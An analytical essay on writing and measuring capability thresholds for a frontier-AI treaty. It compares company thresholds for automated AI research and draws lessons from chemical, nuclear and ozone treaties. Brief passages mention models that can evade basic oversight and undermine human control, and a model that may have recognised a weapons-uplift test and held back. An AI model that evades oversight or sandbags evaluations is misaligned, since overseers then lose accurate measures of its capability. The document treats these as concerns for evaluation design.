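PFHxS failed the numerical test for bioconcentration. In laboratory trout, the factor was about 10 for the carcass and 100 for the liver, at most a fiftieth of the limit. The limit suits chemicals like DDT, which dissolve in fat. PFHxS binds to proteins, and fish can get rid of it through their gills. Animals that breathe air can't do this, and they retain it for much longer. In a study of retired factory workers, the average half-life in the blood was 8.5 years, so a typical worker would still have carried about 44% of the original amount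 ten years after exposure ended. The committee accepted this kind of evidence in place of the fish test, and PFHxS passed the screening in October 2017.

In the second stage, the committee had to decide whether PFHxS warranted global action. The chemical had been found in Arctic wildlife, far from any factory, and in human blood and breast milk, and animal studies showed effects on the liver and thyroid hormones. No single finding was decisive. In 2018 the committee concluded that global action was warranted, and a year later, after comparing the alternatives and their costs, it recommended a ban. The parties agreed in June 2022. Their decision, reproduced in the UK government's *Amendments to the Annexes of the Stockholm Convention on Persistent Organic Pollutants* (2024), cites both the risk profile and the committee's recommendation. The whole process took about five years, including a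 delay caused by the pandemic.

The screening numbers have stayed the same since 2001, yet the treaty has still been able to reach a chemical that one of them would have missed by a factor of fifty. This is a much better record than that of the significant quantity. The flexibility makes decisions somewhat less predictable, because a manufacturer cannot tell from the numbers alone whether its product is safe from a ban, and a committee that is keen to act will often find some "other" reason for concern. The full review in the second stage can correct screening that was too lenient, but a chemical wrongly excluded by a rigid number would never reach that review.

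### The mixtures that the chemical weapons treaty left for later

The Chemical Weapons Convention, which opened for signature in January 1993, bans any toxic chemical that someone intends to use as a weapon, whether or not it is on a list. Its three lists of chemicals, called schedules, determine what companies must declare and where inspectors may go. Schedule 1 is for chemicals with few uses apart from weapons, such as sarin. Schedules 2 and 3 contain chemicals that industry uses to varying degrees. The treaty gives criteria for choosing the chemicals on each schedule. The *Annexure on Chemicals* from India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention reproduces the Schedule 1 criteria, which include past use as a weapon and a close structural resemblance to chemicals already listed. The parties used these criteria to add new nerve agents in 2019, as recorded in the Government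 of Canada's *Amendments to the Convention on the Prohibition of the Development, Production, Stockpiling* (2021).

The schedules listed the chemicals but did not specify when the rules applied to a mixture containing one of them. For Schedule 2, the treaty required companies to declare mixtures with a low concentration of a listed chemical only if the ease of recovering the chemical and its total weight posed a risk, "in accordance with guidelines" that had not yet been written.

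In May 2000 the parties agreed on a limit of 30% for Schedule 3 and the less dangerous part of Schedule 2. Agreeing on a limit for the more toxic chemicals in Schedule 2, known as part A, took much longer. One of them, PFIB, is a poisonous gas that forms as an unwanted by-product when companies make certain fluorinated plastics, so a strict limit would bring ordinary factories into the system. The scientific advisers to the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) gave their technical views in February 2001. In 2008 a review conference "noted with concern" that the issue was still open. The parties settled it in December 2009, in the OPCW's *Guidelines regarding Low-Concentration Limits* (2009), almost seventeen years after the treaty opened for signature and nearly nine after the scientists reported. More science would probably not have sped things up much, since the decision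 mentions the "economic and administrative implications" for the parties.

Under the 2009 rule, nobody has to declare a mixture with 1% or less of a part A chemical. A mixture with between 1% and 10% is exempt only if the yearly amount is below the level that makes a plant subject to inspection. For PFIB, that level is one tonne, according to *Thresholds* by India's National Authority for the Chemical Weapons Convention, and the ordinary declaration threshold is 100 kg.

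Suppose a factory makes 5 tonnes a year of a mixture containing 8% PFIB. It need not declare the 400 kg of PFIB this contains. At 12%, the exemption no longer applies, and the factory must declare its 600 kg. But a much larger factory that makes 500 tonnes of a 1% mixture handles 5 tonnes of PFIB and declares nothing. The treaty required the parties to consider both how easily someone could recover the chemical and how much there was in total. For mixtures this weak, the rule leaves out the total quantity. This may be sensible if recovery is impractical, but drafters should notice the omission.

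Even after states agreed on the number, they set no deadline for applying it. The decision asked them to put the limits into national law "as soon as practicable". A 2013 review called for fuller implementation. The OPCW's *Fifteenth Survey on the Implementation of Decision C-14/DEC.4* (July 2025) still asked governments whether they had put the limits into law and, if not, whether they expected to in 2026. Until every state has done this, identical factories in different countries can have different duties under the same treaty.

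### Choices for the drafter

These cases suggest that a drafter should use both a list and a general criterion. A customs officer or a company lawyer can apply the list without calling an expert, and the general criterion covers items the drafters did not foresee. The text should state how the two relate, because a company will otherwise argue that anything missing from the list is allowed. The trigger list presents its entries as examples. The Chemical Weapons Convention keeps its ban general and uses its schedules only for declarations and inspections.

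Choosing between a number and expert judgement is partly a matter of which comes first. Numbers work well as a quick first filter, provided that someone can still review a case that falls on the wrong side. If crossing a threshold has large consequences, people will design products to stay just below it, so a sliding scale or a second, lower trigger for closer review is worth the extra complexity. Judgement is slower, and an AI body would need to complete the two stages in less than the five years they take now.

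A safety margin can move a limit in the wrong direction. The allowance for manufacturing losses raises the significant quantity, which makes sense for estimating how much material a bomb-maker would need to obtain, but an inspector who wants early warning needs a figure below that amount. The simplest remedy is to publish the experts' best estimate and the working limit separately, and explain the gap. The IAEA would have been embarrassed to announce that a weapon might need 4 kg and that it would inspect for 8 kg because its members would not pay for more. But governments could then have argued openly about money instead of presenting the dispute as one about physics, and a later review could have changed either figure without changing the other.

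A limit also needs a named method of measurement. The 2009 chemical decision gives its percentages without saying whether they are by weight or by volume. If the listed chemical is 1.5 times as dense as the liquid around it, a mixture with 0.8% by volume has about 1.2% by weight, so it is under the 1% limit by one measure and over it by the other. The trout results for PFHxS differed tenfold depending on which part of the fish the scientists tested. The United States and the Soviet Union argued for years over how to measure the yield of nuclear tests. For an AI test, the method would have to specify at least which tools the model may use and how many attempts it gets.

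The final question is when the term must be reviewed. The 1977 experts called their values provisional but set no date for replacing them, and the values are now almost fifty years old. The 2009 decision provided for annual reports and a scheduled review, but these have mostly produced further requests for information. A useful review clause would require the body to publish, by a fixed date, either a new value or its reasons for keeping the old one.

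Sometimes the parties will have to sign before they can agree on a number. They can then include a temporary one that applies until they replace it. The chemical negotiators did not do this for mixtures. Temporary numbers tend to stay, as the 8 kg figure did, so it is safer to start with a strict one, which gives the parties that find it too strict a reason to negotiate a replacement.

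## Writing capability thresholds for frontier AI

A technical body for frontier AI could base its capability thresholds on the ones companies have been writing since 2023. It could compare their wording and look for a rule that all of them have already accepted in some form. AI that automates AI research is a good place to try this. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind each have a threshold for it that refers to a speed-up in AI progress, but the same system could be over one company's threshold and well under another's.

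### The companies' thresholds for automated research

Anthropic's threshold has two conditions, which Anterola and colleagues quote from version 3.2 of its policy, dated April 2026. (Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) had reached version 3.4 by July.) The company must observe or expect "double the rate of progress in AI aggregate capabilities", compared with the rate it would expect without much contribution from AI to the research. It must also be plausible that automation, rather than extra staff or computing power, caused much of the doubling. Doubling means fitting two years of progress into one. If AI training becomes nine times more effective in an ordinary year, it would have to become 81 times more effective (9 × 9) in a year to meet the threshold, not 18 times.

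OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* dates from April 2025, but OpenAI (2026) said in May that the framework remains the foundation of its approach. The framework's "Critical" threshold applies when AI produces a new generation of model "in 1/5th the wall-clock time of equivalent progress in 2024" and sustains that pace for several months.

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) has two thresholds. A model reaches the "acceleration" level if the company has used it to speed up AI development and progress is "substantially accelerating from historical rates". It reaches the "automation" level if it can "fully automate the work of any team of researchers at Google" that works on AI capabilities, at roughly the same total cost.

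Some invented cases show how far these thresholds diverge:

| Case | Anthropic | OpenAI | Google DeepMind |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI triples the pace of progress for a year | Over | Under | Over the acceleration level, if a tripling is "substantial" |
| Growth in computing power slows and progress would halve, but AI keeps it at its usual pace | Over | Under | Under the acceleration level |
| AI could replace any research team at the same cost, but the company has not used it yet | Over, if the company expects a doubling | Unclear | Over the automation level |
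| AI makes progress five times faster for four months, with people still directing the work | Over | Over | Over the acceleration level, under the automation level |

The second case has this result because Anthropic compares progress with what would have happened without AI, whereas the other two companies compare it with past progress. The third is unclear for OpenAI because its threshold also mentions a "superhuman research-scientist". *OpenAI’s red line for AI self-improvement is fundamentally flawed*, a critique from May 2026, argues that the framework gives no criterion for what counts as one.

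One real case is Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview, released in April 2026. Anterola and colleagues estimate that it represented progress at 2.66 times the company's earlier rate. This is faster than the doubling in Anthropic's threshold but much slower than the fivefold speed-up in OpenAI's. Whether the model met Anthropic's threshold depends on what caused the speed-up and how long it lasts.

The thresholds also trigger different requirements. At the Critical level, OpenAI requires safeguards while a model is still in development. Google DeepMind requires its deployment safeguards before outside release or high-risk internal use, but not before further development. The example clause restricts developing AI that can automate AI research, so a threshold that restricts only use would take effect too late.

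### How the companies changed their terms

According to GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, Anthropic's original 2023 policy committed the company to pause development if it could not put adequate protections in place before a model reached the next level. The policy has changed a lot since then, and Anthropic keeps a public log of the changes.

An early Anthropic test of autonomy used placeholder tasks that would take an expert two to eight hours. By October 2024 the company had replaced the tasks, and it acknowledged that its policy could be read as requiring a formal revision before it did so. In March 2025 it split its AI research threshold into two, one for fully automating the work of an entry-level researcher and one for causing a dramatic acceleration in AI progress. On 10 February 2026 it concluded that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the threshold then in question, but said that confidently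 ruling out a crossing was "becoming increasingly difficult" and took more subjective judgement than it would like.

Two weeks later Anthropic rewrote the whole policy, separating what it will do alone from what it recommends to the whole industry. According to *Anthropic Releases Responsible Scaling Policy v3.0 with New Safety Roadmap*, Anthropic admitted that its capability thresholds had turned out "far more ambiguous" than it expected. MarketNews' *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026), a summary of the company's announcement, lists two more reasons for the change: regulation was moving slowly, and one company could hardly meet the requirements for the highest levels alone. In April the company added that it remains free to pause even where the policy does not require it, as any company is.

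The rewritten AI research threshold referred to compressing "two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Readers pointed out that this could mean doubling either AI progress or researchers' productivity. These are very different, because researchers who get twice as much done may still have to wait for computing power. Anthropic clarified in April that it meant progress. By version 3.2, it had removed the base years, as Google DeepMind had from its own threshold. The new baseline is how fast AI would have progressed without help from AI. A reasonable argument for it is that it should exclude a speed-up that comes only from more chips. But nobody can observe that baseline, so an outsider can check the comparison only by trusting somebody's estimate.

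A model can meet the wording of a threshold but not its purpose. Anthropic had a biological threshold for models that "significantly help" capable groups to make weapons far deadlier than past catastrophes. In its report on Claude Opus 4.7, quoted by Anterola and colleagues, Anthropic said that at "face value" the model and "many models already" provided such help. The company still judged that Opus 4.7 had not crossed the threshold, because a literal reading did not match the risk it had in mind. It revised the wording in May. Anthropic may well have been right about the risk, but it was bound by the threshold and also decided not to apply it as written. In an agreement among several companies, the others would have little reason to accept such a decision.

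Google DeepMind made a more useful change in April 2026, when it added "tracked" levels for significant but less than severe harm. One covers models that understand their situation and can avoid basic oversight well enough that the company cannot rule out their undermining human control. A lower level gives a developer time to prepare before a model reaches the main one. But *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* notes that the framework still depends on the company's internal judgement.

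Automated research receives especially little outside scrutiny. According to the critique of OpenAI's threshold, outside evaluators, including the American government's testing centre, tested GPT-5.5 for both biological and cyber risks, but nobody outside OpenAI tested it for self-improvement.

### What experts agree on

Most experts would not leave these decisions to the companies. *Survey on thresholds for advanced AI systems* (Schuett, Choi and colleagues, 2025) reports an autumn 2024 survey of 166 people, out of 379 invited. Researchers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, the OECD and the University of Oxford sent 268 of the invitations to the OECD's network of AI experts and the rest to other AI researchers. Participants rated 98 statements on a five-point scale from strong disagreement to strong agreement. The public could also comment in a separate consultation.

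Participants generally agreed that neither companies nor governments should set thresholds alone. They wanted several types of threshold, each with its own purpose, that outsiders could verify and governments could enforce. Most thought a company should publicly disclose when it crosses a threshold, but they did not agree on what else it should do. Schuett and colleagues also asked whether thresholds should be quantitative, but they do not list this among the qualities participants agreed on. This fits the companies' experience fairly well, since a number helps only if someone outside the company can check it.

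Respondents were divided over the role of compute thresholds, how many levels there should be, and how to justify a particular threshold. Some doubted that thresholds were a suitable tool. The questionnaire never asked about this directly, and Schuett and colleagues acknowledge that it may have implied that thresholds are desirable. About 160 people answered the first question and about 113 answered the last. The answers are also two years old, so they are better evidence about who should set thresholds than about which thresholds would suit today's models.

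### Basing the limit on harm

One way to justify a capability threshold is to derive it from a risk threshold. The risk threshold can also be used directly. Koessler and colleagues give several reasons for using risk thresholds. A company can compare very different dangers on one scale and spend its safety budget where it reduces harm most, although they concede that it could do this with risk estimates alone. Risk thresholds also remain useful over time, because a regulator can fix the acceptable harm and let companies find better ways to stay below it. Setting the threshold before anyone estimates a particular model's risk also makes it harder to adjust the acceptable risk to fit the estimate.

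Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object more strongly to the alternatives. They argue that AI companies and AI safety organisations have lowered the safety standard, particularly for military AI, by replacing established safety methods with their own ill-defined terms. They want AI in defence and other critical systems to meet the risk thresholds that already apply to those systems.

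The usual reply is that nobody can estimate the risks of frontier AI well enough. Aviation regulators can learn from decades of crashes, while participants in the 2024 survey pointed to a lack of reliable methods for estimating AI risk. Without a reliable estimate, a harm-based threshold can also be vaguer than a capability threshold. For example, Google DeepMind's cyber threshold refers to "additional expected harm at severe scale", and it is hard to see how an outsider would test a model against that.

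Anterola and colleagues tried to do the calculation for cyberattacks. Their aim is a common minimum threshold with a shared way of measuring it, which companies could exceed if they wanted stricter rules. For each type of attack, they calculate N × P × H (attempts, chance of success, harm per success) with and without AI. The harm that AI adds is

Σ (N₁ × P₁ × H₁ − N₀ × P₀ × H₀)

where 1 means with AI, 0 means without it, and Σ means adding up all the types of attack.

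They begin with an estimate that cybercrime costs the world about $500 billion a year without AI, and divide this among ten types of attack. For ransomware and similar attacks on large companies, they assume 50,000 attempts a year, a 50% success rate and $4 million of harm per success, or $100 billion in all. They assume that a model as capable as Mythos Preview adds 5,000 attempts, of which 60% succeed:

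5,000 × 0.6 × $4 million = $12 billion

Across all ten types, AI adds $67.9 billion a year in estimated damage if the public can use the model online. The paper doubles this figure if the developer publishes the model for anyone to download, and reduces it to about $0.3 billion if only vetted customers have access. It uses $1 billion as a reference point because California's law treats an incident as catastrophic at that amount of property damage, though it acknowledges that the law's figure is for one incident and its own is for a year. To stay below $1 billion, a developer would have to cut dangerous access to about 1.5% of what it would be if the public could use the model online.

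The $500 billion estimate is very uncertain, with a 90% confidence interval of $100 billion to $1 trillion. This matters little for public access, where the added harm ranges from $13.6 billion to $135.8 billion and even the low end is far above the reference point. The objection that risk estimates are too uncertain is therefore only partly right, because an estimate that is off by a factor of five can still settle a decision when the harm is far from the reference point.

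The result for vetted customers is much shakier, because it depends on guesses about how well vetting works. Anterola and colleagues admit that no measurements support these guesses, that they chose the other inputs themselves to illustrate the method, and that they ignored AI's benefits for defenders. Ignoring those benefits overstates the harm, but the calculation also understates it by applying AI's higher success rate only to the additional attempts. If the original 50,000 attempts also succeeded 60% of the time instead of 50%, this would add another $20 billion for large companies alone.

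### Proposed thresholds for cyber and biological misuse

Anterola and colleagues base their proposed cyber threshold on a simulated attack on a corporate network rather than on the dollar figures. A model would need stronger safeguards once it completes all 32 steps of the attack while reading and writing no more than 100 million tokens (short pieces of text). They propose higher thresholds for finding software flaws without help and for attacking well-defended targets.

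No model had completed the simulated attack before 2026. In April of that year, GPT-5.5 completed it in two of ten attempts and Mythos Preview in six of ten. OpenAI classified GPT-5.5 as "High" risk and added safeguards. Anthropic had removed cyberattacks from its policy's thresholds in February, so Mythos Preview, the more capable model, crossed none of them. The proposed threshold would have covered both models.

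This threshold is a good example of one that an outsider can check, but it has two problems. The first is statistical. To stop one lucky attempt from deciding the result, the rule requires the lower end of a confidence interval for the success rate to be above zero. But with the type of interval chosen, a single success is enough to meet this requirement. A model that succeeds 5% of the time would have a 40% chance of crossing the threshold in ten attempts and a chance of over 99% in a hundred, so the rule's strictness depends largely on the number of attempts. The proposal says that the body should fix this number in advance but does not suggest one.

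The other problem is that the threshold has little to do with most of the harm in their own calculation. About 73% of the $67.9 billion comes from simple, common crimes such as phishing. They estimate that a model that never completes the simulated attack would still add $49.9 billion of harm a year, about fifty times the reference point. They describe the threshold as marking a change in what models can do, which seems reasonable, but the threshold does not follow from a limit on expected harm.

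For biological weapons they could only describe what a threshold should eventually look like. It would combine expert estimates of how much AI helps at each stage of an attack, and apply if the 90th percentile of the results exceeded a set figure, such as a doubled chance of success. A one-in-ten chance of such an increase would be enough. The help would have to come at the hard stages: obtaining the materials, preparing the weapon and delivering it. Some of these stages are less of an obstacle than they look, because an attacker can choose among several routes. With three independent routes that each work 10% of the time, the chance that at least one works is

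1 − 0.9³ = 27%

The estimates do not exist yet. In Anthropic's trials, Claude Opus 4 multiplied people's scores on a weapons-planning exercise by 1.82 and Opus 4.5 by 1.97, just short of the company's warning level of 2. The next model seemed slightly less helpful. The trials were small and Anthropic gave no margins of error, so the differences could be noise, and the later model may also have recognised the test and held back. A larger problem is that almost no sophisticated biological attacks have occurred to check the estimates against. Better surveys of experts would make the estimates more consistent but could not confirm them.

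### Basing the limit on the rate of progress

Anterola and colleagues do not try to estimate harm from automated AI research, which has no precedent. They start from what the companies have already accepted. Anthropic's threshold requires progress at twice the normal rate for a year, which gives one extra year's worth of progress. OpenAI's requires five times the normal rate for several months. After m months, that gives

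(5 − 1) × m / 12 = m / 3

extra years. The two are equal when m is 3. They therefore propose a common threshold of progress at five times the normal rate for at least three months. They consider this compatible with Google DeepMind's wording as well, since "substantially" could mean almost anything.

The threshold uses the Epoch Capabilities Index to measure progress. The index combines many AI tests into one score and can add new tests as models master the old ones. The rate of progress is the rise in a company's best score from one model to a later one, divided by the time between them, which must be at least three months. The normal rate comes from a fixed period in the past because, with a moving baseline, a steady acceleration would keep raising the normal rate and might never cross the threshold.

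Mythos Preview scored 161, up from 145 for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out 134 days earlier. That is a rise of 43.6 points a year, or 2.66 times the normal rate. The normal rate of 16.4 points a year is based on two older Claude models, between which scores rose from 122 to 138 in 357 days. Mythos Preview would have needed a score of about 175 to reach five times the normal rate.

They acknowledge this method's weaknesses. They read the scores off a chart, and Anthropic had calculated those scores from a different set of tests than Epoch's. A company could also delay a release to make its progress look slower. If a model scored 175 but came out two months later, the ratio would fall from 5 to about 3.5. Auditors would therefore need to know both when the company finished training the model and when it released it.

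The index also can't show why progress sped up. Epoch AI, the research group behind it, found that progress has been two to three times faster among "reasoning" models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. The ratio for Mythos Preview is within that range, so the speedup may have little to do with automated research. Anterola and colleagues reply that faster progress warrants extra precautions whatever its cause, because society has less time to prepare. Their threshold would then be a limit on speed, which may be worth having but is not what the example clause restricts.

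A more serious weakness is that the threshold would miss a lot of AI-driven progress. If AI tripled the rate of progress for a year, it would add two extra years' worth of progress, twice as much as Anthropic's threshold requires, without ever reaching a factor of five. A company also crosses the threshold only after three months at five times the normal rate, when it has already made fifteen months' worth of progress. The threshold is therefore useful as a backstop, but a clause about developing such AI also needs an earlier warning.

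### Drafting the example clause

A drafter could define the main terms of the example clause like this:

> "AI research" means work that makes general-purpose AI models more capable, or achieves the same capability with less computing power. It includes choosing what to study, designing and running experiments, writing the code that trains and runs models, and interpreting results. An AI system can "automate" AI research if it can do at least half of this work, measured by the hours a skilled person would need, to the standard that developers accept from their own staff. A person may assign a task and check the result, but may not help in between. The system may cost up to ten times as much as the person. An "AI system" is a model together with its tools and any number of copies working with it.

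The definition of AI research combines a general criterion with a list of examples, as the nuclear trigger list does. It covers the choice of what to study, because a system that did everything else would still leave people in control of the research direction. It leaves out chip design, which affects AI progress more slowly and could have its own rule. The definition of a system includes tools and copies because acceleration will come from models built into a company's working methods rather than from a model alone, as Google DeepMind expects.

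Google DeepMind's automation level requires AI to cost about the same as the staff it replaces. The draft allows ten times as much, because a company in a race might pay extra for speed and the cost of running a given model tends to fall.

Half is a choice too, but not an arbitrary one. Suppose that AI takes over a share f of the work and does it instantly, and that researchers' time is the only thing that limits progress. Research then goes faster by a factor of

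1 / (1 − f)

Automating half the work doubles the speed of progress, which corresponds to Anthropic's threshold. A fivefold increase, as in OpenAI's threshold, requires automating 80% of the work. In practice, experiments also need computing power, so automating half the work would probably less than double the speed. A party that worries more about missing the danger than about false alarms might still want to set the threshold at half.

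Recent figures from OpenAI show how much depends on these choices. In October 2026 its agents completed 46% of the research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, without help, up from 23% in March, according to OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026). The average hides large differences. As Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks but stumble on core software*, reported, the agents succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed at 75% of tasks that involved writing the complex code used to run models. Whether they "can automate AI research" depends on the wording:

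| Possible test | Result in October 2026 |
|---|---|
| Completes at least one research task without help | Passed |
| Completes half the tasks in at least one kind of research | Passed, with 79% |
| Completes half of all two-to-four-hour tasks | Narrowly missed, with 46% |
| Completes half the tasks in every kind of research | Missed, with 25% in one kind |
| Replaces a whole research team | Missed, since people still set the priorities |

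The number of attempts also matters. If attempts were independent, a 46% success rate would rise to 71% with two attempts. The real increase would be smaller, because an agent that fails once will often fail again for the same reason, but it could easily bring the rate above 50%.

The draft's ban on help would also exclude successes in which people stepped in. Fortune (2026) reported in September that this had happened at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that took OpenAI's agents four to eight hours. Fortune's figure refers to the agents' working time, while the 46% refers to the time a person would need, so a treaty that said only "four-hour tasks" would not specify which was meant.

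The most direct candidate for the indicators the draft needs is the share of a developer's real tasks that AI agents complete without help. This would exclude work that nobody gives to the agents, including most high-level planning. The developer also partly controls the figure. Researchers who trust their agents more will give them harder tasks, which can lower the success rate even as the agents improve.

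A fixed set of test tasks would let the body compare companies, but it would miss many of the complications of real research, such as unclear goals and other people's code. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculated that, for tasks AI completes 80% of the time, extrapolating from test results gave task lengths 33 times longer than OpenAI's internal data and 41 times longer than Google's. If that is roughly right, a test-based indicator would be triggered long before AI could do the same work inside a company. Parties that want an early warning might accept this if they know about the gap.

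The body could also count experiments. Fortune reported that the number run by each OpenAI researcher reached a record in August. But a rise could include many experiments that were not worth running, and a system with better judgement might run fewer. Google DeepMind's idea of replacing a whole team with AI would be the most convincing test, but it would be expensive and would miss an AI that makes every team three times faster without replacing any of them.

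The best early indicator is probably the share of real tasks a model can complete, measured on a sample chosen by the body, not the developer. The body can check this against a fixed test set and use the rate of progress to detect what both miss. Crossing a threshold on any of the three should trigger a quick review by the body rather than settle the matter, because each measure can be wrong in a different direction.

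The parties would still have to choose the numbers. If OpenAI's 46% on the two-to-four-hour tasks kept rising as fast as it did between March and October, it would pass 50% in little more than a month. A limit of 50% would therefore apply almost as soon as the parties agreed to it, so some of them would probably ask for a higher one.

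## Measuring whether a threshold has been crossed

Without an agreed way to measure whether a limit has been crossed, parties can judge the same event differently, and an accusation of cheating may be a disagreement about method. The United States and the Soviet Union had this kind of dispute for much of the 1980s, even though the limit itself was very precise.

### The 150-kiloton limit

In the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, the two countries promised not to test nuclear weapons underground with a yield above 150 kilotons, the energy of 150,000 tonnes of TNT. Neither had instruments at the other's test site, so each estimated yields from seismic waves that reached stations thousands of kilometres away. The magnitude m of the waves rises with the yield Y roughly as

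m = a + b × log₁₀ Y

where b is about 0.8 and a depends on the local rock. The main Soviet site, near Semipalatinsk in Kazakhstan, is on old, cold rock that carries seismic waves well. The rock deep under the American site in Nevada is hotter and absorbs more of their energy, so a Soviet test looked bigger from a distance than an American test of the same yield. American scientists could work out a for Nevada because they knew the yields of their own tests. For Semipalatinsk they had to estimate a correction.

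Suppose that the right correction was 0.4 of a magnitude unit. An analyst who made no correction would overstate the yield by a factor of

10^(0.4 / 0.8) ≈ 3.2

and a legal test of 150 kilotons would look like one of about 470. An analyst who corrected by only 0.2 would get about 270. Both would report a violation that had not happened.

The real dispute was similar. From 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that several Soviet tests were a "likely violation", but many seismologists outside government thought its correction was too small. In 1986 the CIA reportedly changed its method, which lowered its estimates of Soviet yields by about a fifth. Two years later, Congress's Office of Technology Assessment concluded that the seismic evidence was consistent with Soviet compliance.

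The negotiators had foreseen the problem. A protocol to the treaty required each side to disclose the yields of two past tests from each geologically distinct area, which would have let the other side work out the value of a. But the countries would exchange this data only when they ratified the treaty, and the United States held back from ratifying partly because it did not trust its measurements.

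The Joint Verification Experiment of 1988 got around this problem. In August, Soviet scientists measured an American explosion in Nevada, and in September, American scientists measured a Soviet one at Semipalatinsk. The Americans favoured a method that uses a cable in a hole close to the bomb. The shock wave crushes the cable as it spreads, and the speed at which the cable shortens gives the yield. The Soviet side preferred seismic measurement, which is less intrusive. The teams tried both, so seismologists could compare the seismic magnitude with a yield known from the cable readings. In 1990 the two governments signed a new protocol that allowed both methods, and the treaty came into force that December, sixteen years after it was signed.

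Parties to an AI agreement could do something similar before they ratify it. Testers from each side would examine the same model using both sides' methods. Ideally, people would have used that model long enough to know how it performs in real work. The parties would then know how much their methods' results differ before either had a reason to accuse the other.

### Trials before the treaty

A ban on all nuclear tests is harder to monitor than a limit on large ones, because a seismic network has to distinguish small explosions anywhere in the world from thousands of earthquakes. In 1976, twenty years before such a treaty existed, the disarmament conference in Geneva set up the Group of Scientific Experts to design a system for sharing seismic data. Governments on both sides of the Cold War sent seismologists. The group had no mandate to judge whether anyone had broken a promise, which probably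 helped it survive long periods when the political talks stalled.

It ran three trials. In 1984, stations in more than thirty countries sent basic readings, such as when a wave arrived and how strong it was. In 1991, they sent full recordings to four experimental data centres. Reconciling the centres' results was so cumbersome that the third trial, which began in January 1995, used only one. Diplomats were negotiating the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty during that trial, and the treaty adopted much the same design, with a core of stations that send data continuously and a larger group that supply it on request. The treaty has not entered into force, but its network recorded all six of North Korea's declared tests.

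The scientists could therefore correct a poor design before any country's compliance depended on it, and the diplomats could argue about a network that already existed. There won't be twenty years to do this for frontier AI, but a trial can start before a treaty. In December 2025, nine countries and the EU agreed to refocus their network of AI safety institutes on measurement, according to CADE's *International network refocuses on advanced AI measurement and evaluation science*. They could start by each testing the same model separately and publishing how much their results differ. But China is not a member, and the Geneva trials were useful largely because the main rivals took part.

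### When reports and measurements disagree

An agreement could avoid much of this work by letting each party report on itself. The Montreal Protocol relies on self-reporting for HFC-23, a by-product of making the refrigerant HCFC-22. According to the environmental policy institute IISD, the gas lasts for 222 years in the atmosphere and warms the climate 14,800 times as much as the same mass of carbon dioxide over a century. A 2016 amendment requires factories to destroy it. Incinerators can destroy 99.9% of it at little cost, as Inside Climate News' *A Restricted Climate Super Pollutant Is Pumped Out at Far Higher Levels* reports.

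Scientists can check the parties' reports against the air. Global emissions in a year are roughly the increase in the amount in the atmosphere plus the amount that broke down. For a gas this durable, less than half a percent breaks down each year, so most of what factories release shows up in the measurements. TEAP's *Response to Decision XXXVII/2* (2026) compares the two approaches for 2024:

| HFC-23 in 2024 | Tonnes |
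|---|---|
| Generated by factories, before any destruction | 23,809 |
| Emissions that parties reported from these factories | 1,003 |
| Reported emissions plus estimates for all other known sources | 1,500–3,500 |
| Emissions calculated from the atmosphere | 14,000 ± 1,000 |

The factories' reported emissions are about 7% of the emissions inferred from atmospheric measurements. If the missing gas comes from the same factories, about half of what they generate is escaping, rather than the 4% implied by their reports. Known errors in the atmospheric method are too small to explain the gap. The *SAP Report on HFC-23*, by TEAP's sister body, the Scientific Assessment Panel, had already found a gap of 11,400–12,800 tonnes for 2023 that other known sources could not explain.

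A global total does not identify who is responsible. That requires monitoring stations near the source, and few exist. Air samples from Gosan, on a South Korean island facing the East China Sea, suggest that China kept emitting large amounts after accepting the amendment in 2021, according to Inside Climate News. At the parties' 2025 meeting, one delegation proposed asking the expert panels for more detail on eastern China, where a discrepancy began around 2015. Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *37th Meeting of the Parties to the Montreal Protocol* (2025) reports that negotiators removed the wording after an "intense discussion" about whether to name a region at all.

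The Ozone Secretariat reported that in November 2026 the parties encouraged one another to share atmospheric data and analysis voluntarily, and asked the scientific panel for more work. They also discussed new monitoring stations in regions that have few, but could not agree on matters such as how host countries would operate them, and adopted no decision. So the independent measurement has not yet forced anyone to act. But without it, the parties would have only the reported figure of 1,003 tonnes and no reason to think anything was wrong.

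AI has no equivalent of the atmosphere, where outsiders can measure emissions without the emitter's help. Anyone can test a model once it is public, but a model that a company uses only internally leaves little trace outside. Measuring such a model independently requires the company's cooperation or a legal power to compel it.

### How METR measures time horizons

METR's time horizon is the best-known independent measurement of the abilities in the example clause. It is the length of task that a model completes with a 50% success rate, where length is how long the task takes a skilled person. It measures how hard the tasks are, and models usually finish them several times faster than people do.

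METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the procedure. METR collects self-contained tasks, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, that a computer can score. It pays professionals with about five years' experience to do them as fast as they can, and takes an average of the successful times. The model then attempts each task several times. METR checks the results for cheating and fits a curve to the successes and failures. In a simplified form of the equation in METR's *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), the chance that a model completes a task of length t is

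p = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)

where h is the time horizon and β is how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, p is one half.

The choice of one half matters a lot. Claude Opus 4.6 had a time horizon of about 12 hours. With β at 0.6, which roughly fits that model's results, the length of task it would complete 80% of the time is

12 × (1/4)^(1/0.6) ≈ 1.2 hours

or a tenth as long. A treaty that mentioned a "12-hour time horizon" without a success rate could therefore mean either of two very different models.

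*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reported that public models had reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on a new set of harder tasks, and that the figure was doubling about every 3.6 months. At that rate it grows tenfold in a year. METR needed the new tasks because it considered measurements above 16 hours on the old set unreliable.

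METR found that with the old set of about 230 tasks, the range of plausible time horizons often extended a factor of two in both directions, mainly because the result depends on which tasks are in the set. When METR left out the publicly available tasks, the time horizon of Opus 4.6 fell from 11 hours 59 minutes to 7 hours 11 minutes. One possible explanation was that the model had seen those tasks in training, but Anthropic said it had not trained on them, and METR suspects that the drop only shows how much a few tasks can affect the result.

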